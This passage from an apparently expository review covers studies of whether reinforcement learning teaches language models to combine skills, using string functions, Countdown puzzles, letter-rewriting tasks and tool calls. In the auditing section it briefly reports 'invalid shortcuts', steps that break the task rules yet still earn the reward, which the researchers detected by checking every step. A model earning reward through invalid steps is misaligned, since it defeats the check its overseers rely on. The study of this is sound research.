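Branching adds another difficulty because the model has to choose which branch to work on when two are ready. Single tasks never involve this choice, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't guarantee success on tasks that branch.

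The reverse direction is easier because the first step of a composed task is itself a single task. If a mistake in that step always spoils the result, a model that completes 95% of composed tasks must get at least 95% of the first steps right. This shows how the asymmetry can arise, but the limit is a worst case and does not prove that unfamiliar inputs caused the failures in the experiment.

Practice on composed tasks did not make up for missing skills either. Tasks such as building trees from points in several dimensions needed new skills, and practice brought only modest gains on them.

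A small pilot with tool calls showed the same asymmetry. Its single tasks required one function call and its composed tasks several, such as requests for the weather in several cities. Training on single calls did not carry over well to multiple calls, while training on multiple calls worked for both. But the weather requests are independent, so the model never needs the result of one call to make another. A model trained only on single calls may just have learned to stop after one.

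### A case where composition did not appear

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) describe a result in *Select and Improve* as "in tension with" Yuan and colleagues' findings. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with 11 numbers, written as symbols instead of the usual digits. In the composed problems, the answer to one part was used in the next. In one example, *x* × 5 = 5 gives *x* = 1, and then *x* + *y* = 1 gives *y* = 0.

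The researchers trained two versions of the model on worked solutions. Both learned to solve single problems, but only one was also given two-part problems. The researchers then trained both with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version that had been given two-part problems improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, although it had the necessary skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition to longer chains but does not teach it from scratch.

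Another experiment supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly works with what a model already has. Some problems were easier to solve by applying the steps forwards, and others by undoing them from the result. Models that had learned only the forward method scored 57.0% on long problems before reinforcement learning and 58.3% after it. Models that had learned both methods rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem. Backward-only models also improved, from 24.5% to 50.8%, but almost entirely on the problems that suited their method, and no new method appeared in any of the models.

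### New structure or only greater length

Success on longer chains may show only that a model can repeat a familiar procedure more times. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown puzzles to separate greater length from new structure. They trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers, and classified each solution by its pattern. For example, 9 / 3 + 7 = 10 has the pattern A / B + C.

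The test of length used larger puzzles. Given 32 attempts at each, the models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles at least once, and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles.

To test structure, the researchers removed the pattern A / B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern extending it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the missing patterns, first with three numbers and later with four. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already write such expressions, but it hardly ever wrote one that solved the puzzle it was given. The training therefore seems to have taught it when to use an arrangement it could already produce.

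This is good evidence of recombination without added length, although the new structure was partly familiar because the pattern A × B + C, which has the same shape, remained in training. Park and colleagues also criticise Yuan and colleagues for varying only the length of chains. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the string test included new pairs of functions at the trained length. But Yuan and colleagues report results only by the number of functions, which hides any differences between structures.

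Those differences can be large, and an average over random combinations would hide them. In four-number puzzles where division came last, the smallest model got 88% of balanced expressions right, meaning those that divide one pair of numbers by another. It got 77% right when the more complicated part was on the left, and 61% when it was on the right, as in A / (B − C / D). A model that writes from left to right has to write "A /" before the part that makes dividing A useful. The pattern was weaker in the seven-billion-parameter model, at 91%, 83% and 80%, and with subtraction that model did slightly better when the complicated part was on the right.

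### Auditing every step

A model can also reach a correct final answer through invalid steps. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which a program can check every step. They trained a small transformer from scratch, so they knew all of its earlier training data. The model learned rules for replacing groups of letters, such as dff with b. It then had to shorten a string until only a target letter remained.

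The answer could be at most 256 tokens long. On harder problems, this left too little room to apply the rules one at a time, so the model needed shortcuts. The researchers sorted these into three kinds:

- **Sequential shortcuts** combine steps that depend on each other. If ae becomes c and bc becomes a, the model can turn bae directly into a.
- **Parallel shortcuts** combine independent steps. If dff becomes b and ae becomes c, the model can turn dffae directly into bc.
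- **Invalid shortcuts** do not follow from the rules, but may still lead to the right final letter and earn the reward.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps, then increasingly used valid shortcuts, and reused many of them on later problems. The researchers checked each shortcut against the rules, so they could rule out that the model had succeeded mainly through invalid steps.

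Next-token training on successful attempts worked less well and produced many more invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that this method trains a model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including bad ones, while reinforcement learning also discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts. This could help explain the poor next-token result with string functions. When He and colleagues used correct solutions written by a program, next-token training worked well on problems of the trained sizes, but accuracy fell sharply on larger ones.

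Earlier training still made a large difference. The model learned valid shortcuts reliably only if its first training had included enough runs of consecutive shortening steps. Training with the same share of shortening steps, but in which they came in a row less often, was much less effective. So reinforcement learning produced complete solutions that the earlier model almost never found, but it built them from short chains the model had already seen.

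Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits. It first learned to remove one component at a time, without seeing the shortcuts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve one step at a time, using a valid shortcut each time. It also learned one shortcut that training had never required, based on the fact that "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits. Memorised strings cannot explain these results, because the variable names changed between problems.

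### What might explain the disagreement

The conflicting studies differ most clearly in how often the model could succeed at the start. If every attempt at a problem fails, this kind of reinforcement learning has no success to learn from. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-part problems, some of which their model could probably already solve, with 16 attempts at each. If 10% of attempts succeed, 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one success. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of three to five parts, with eight attempts at each. If only 0.1% of attempts succeed, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success.

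*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on composed examples first brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Direct reinforcement learning had twice the token budget, so its failure was not due to too little training.

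The models also began with different experience. Nested function calls are common in computer code, so the model that Yuan and colleagues used had probably met many of them before the experiment. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly object that reinforcement learning may have strengthened a habit of composition from this earlier training. The string experiment controlled which functions the model combined, but not its earlier experience of combining functions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a smaller model and an unfamiliar format, and their training on single problems may have taught it to stop after one part.

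Model size alone is unlikely to determine whether a model learns to compose skills. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, as well as Llama-3.1-8B. They found that a few supervised examples taught composition if no shortcut could solve them. Ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect, and reinforcement learning maintained the ability without extending it to deeper combinations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning did extend composition from two parts to more. The tasks may explain the difference, because Ma and Anand's models had to find a program, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic problems stated every step.

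It also matters whether the model has already learned the component skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used questions that required recalling some facts and reading others from the prompt. A model that had practised each skill separately nearly doubled its score after reinforcement learning on combined questions. Models that had practised only on combined questions started at about the same level but gained almost nothing. This need not contradict He and colleagues' experiment, in which composed practice succeeded, because their starting model could already perform many of the single operations.

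Most of these results fit the moderate view that reinforcement learning can make rare combinations reliable and extend short ones, but struggles if the model almost never combines the skills correctly beforehand. One could test this directly by taking the arithmetic model that had seen only single problems, measuring its success on two-part problems, and training it on those with reinforcement learning before moving to longer ones. If the model occasionally succeeded on two-part problems but still learned nothing, its starting success rate could not alone explain the failure.

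### From small models to deployed agents

The models in the five main experiments had at most eight billion parameters, and most of their tasks had exact rules and short, checkable answers. The string and data-structure tasks specified which operations to perform and in what order. An agent usually has to work out the plan itself, use tools, and recover from mistakes. Countdown is closer to an agent's work because the model has to find the arrangement itself, but it involves only a few numbers and four operations.

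Some evidence comes from more realistic work. In the earlier web experiment by Pham-Dinh and colleagues, training on mostly single interactions greatly improved those interactions but hardly changed success on full tasks, much as He and colleagues found with data structures. Park and colleagues also examined Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a much larger model that writes formal proofs. Proofs with the more complicated part last made up 35% of its supervised training examples, but only 29% of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. This fits the Countdown result, but the researchers did not have the model from before reinforcement learning, so they compared its later proofs with the training examples instead.

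The experiments show that a model can perform each skill almost perfectly and still fail almost completely at tasks that combine them, so a list of an agent's individual skills is a poor guide to what it can combine. They cannot show whether a particular commercial agent composes skills, because its developer may have trained it on millions of combinations, and a much larger model may need fewer examples of each.

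A developer could run the same kind of experiment on a real agent. For example, it could train the agent on a calendar, a database and an email program, but leave out every task that passes information from the database to email. Success on those tasks would be evidence of composition, provided the model's earlier training data did not contain similar tasks. Outside testers could use these tasks too if the developer told them which combinations it had left out.
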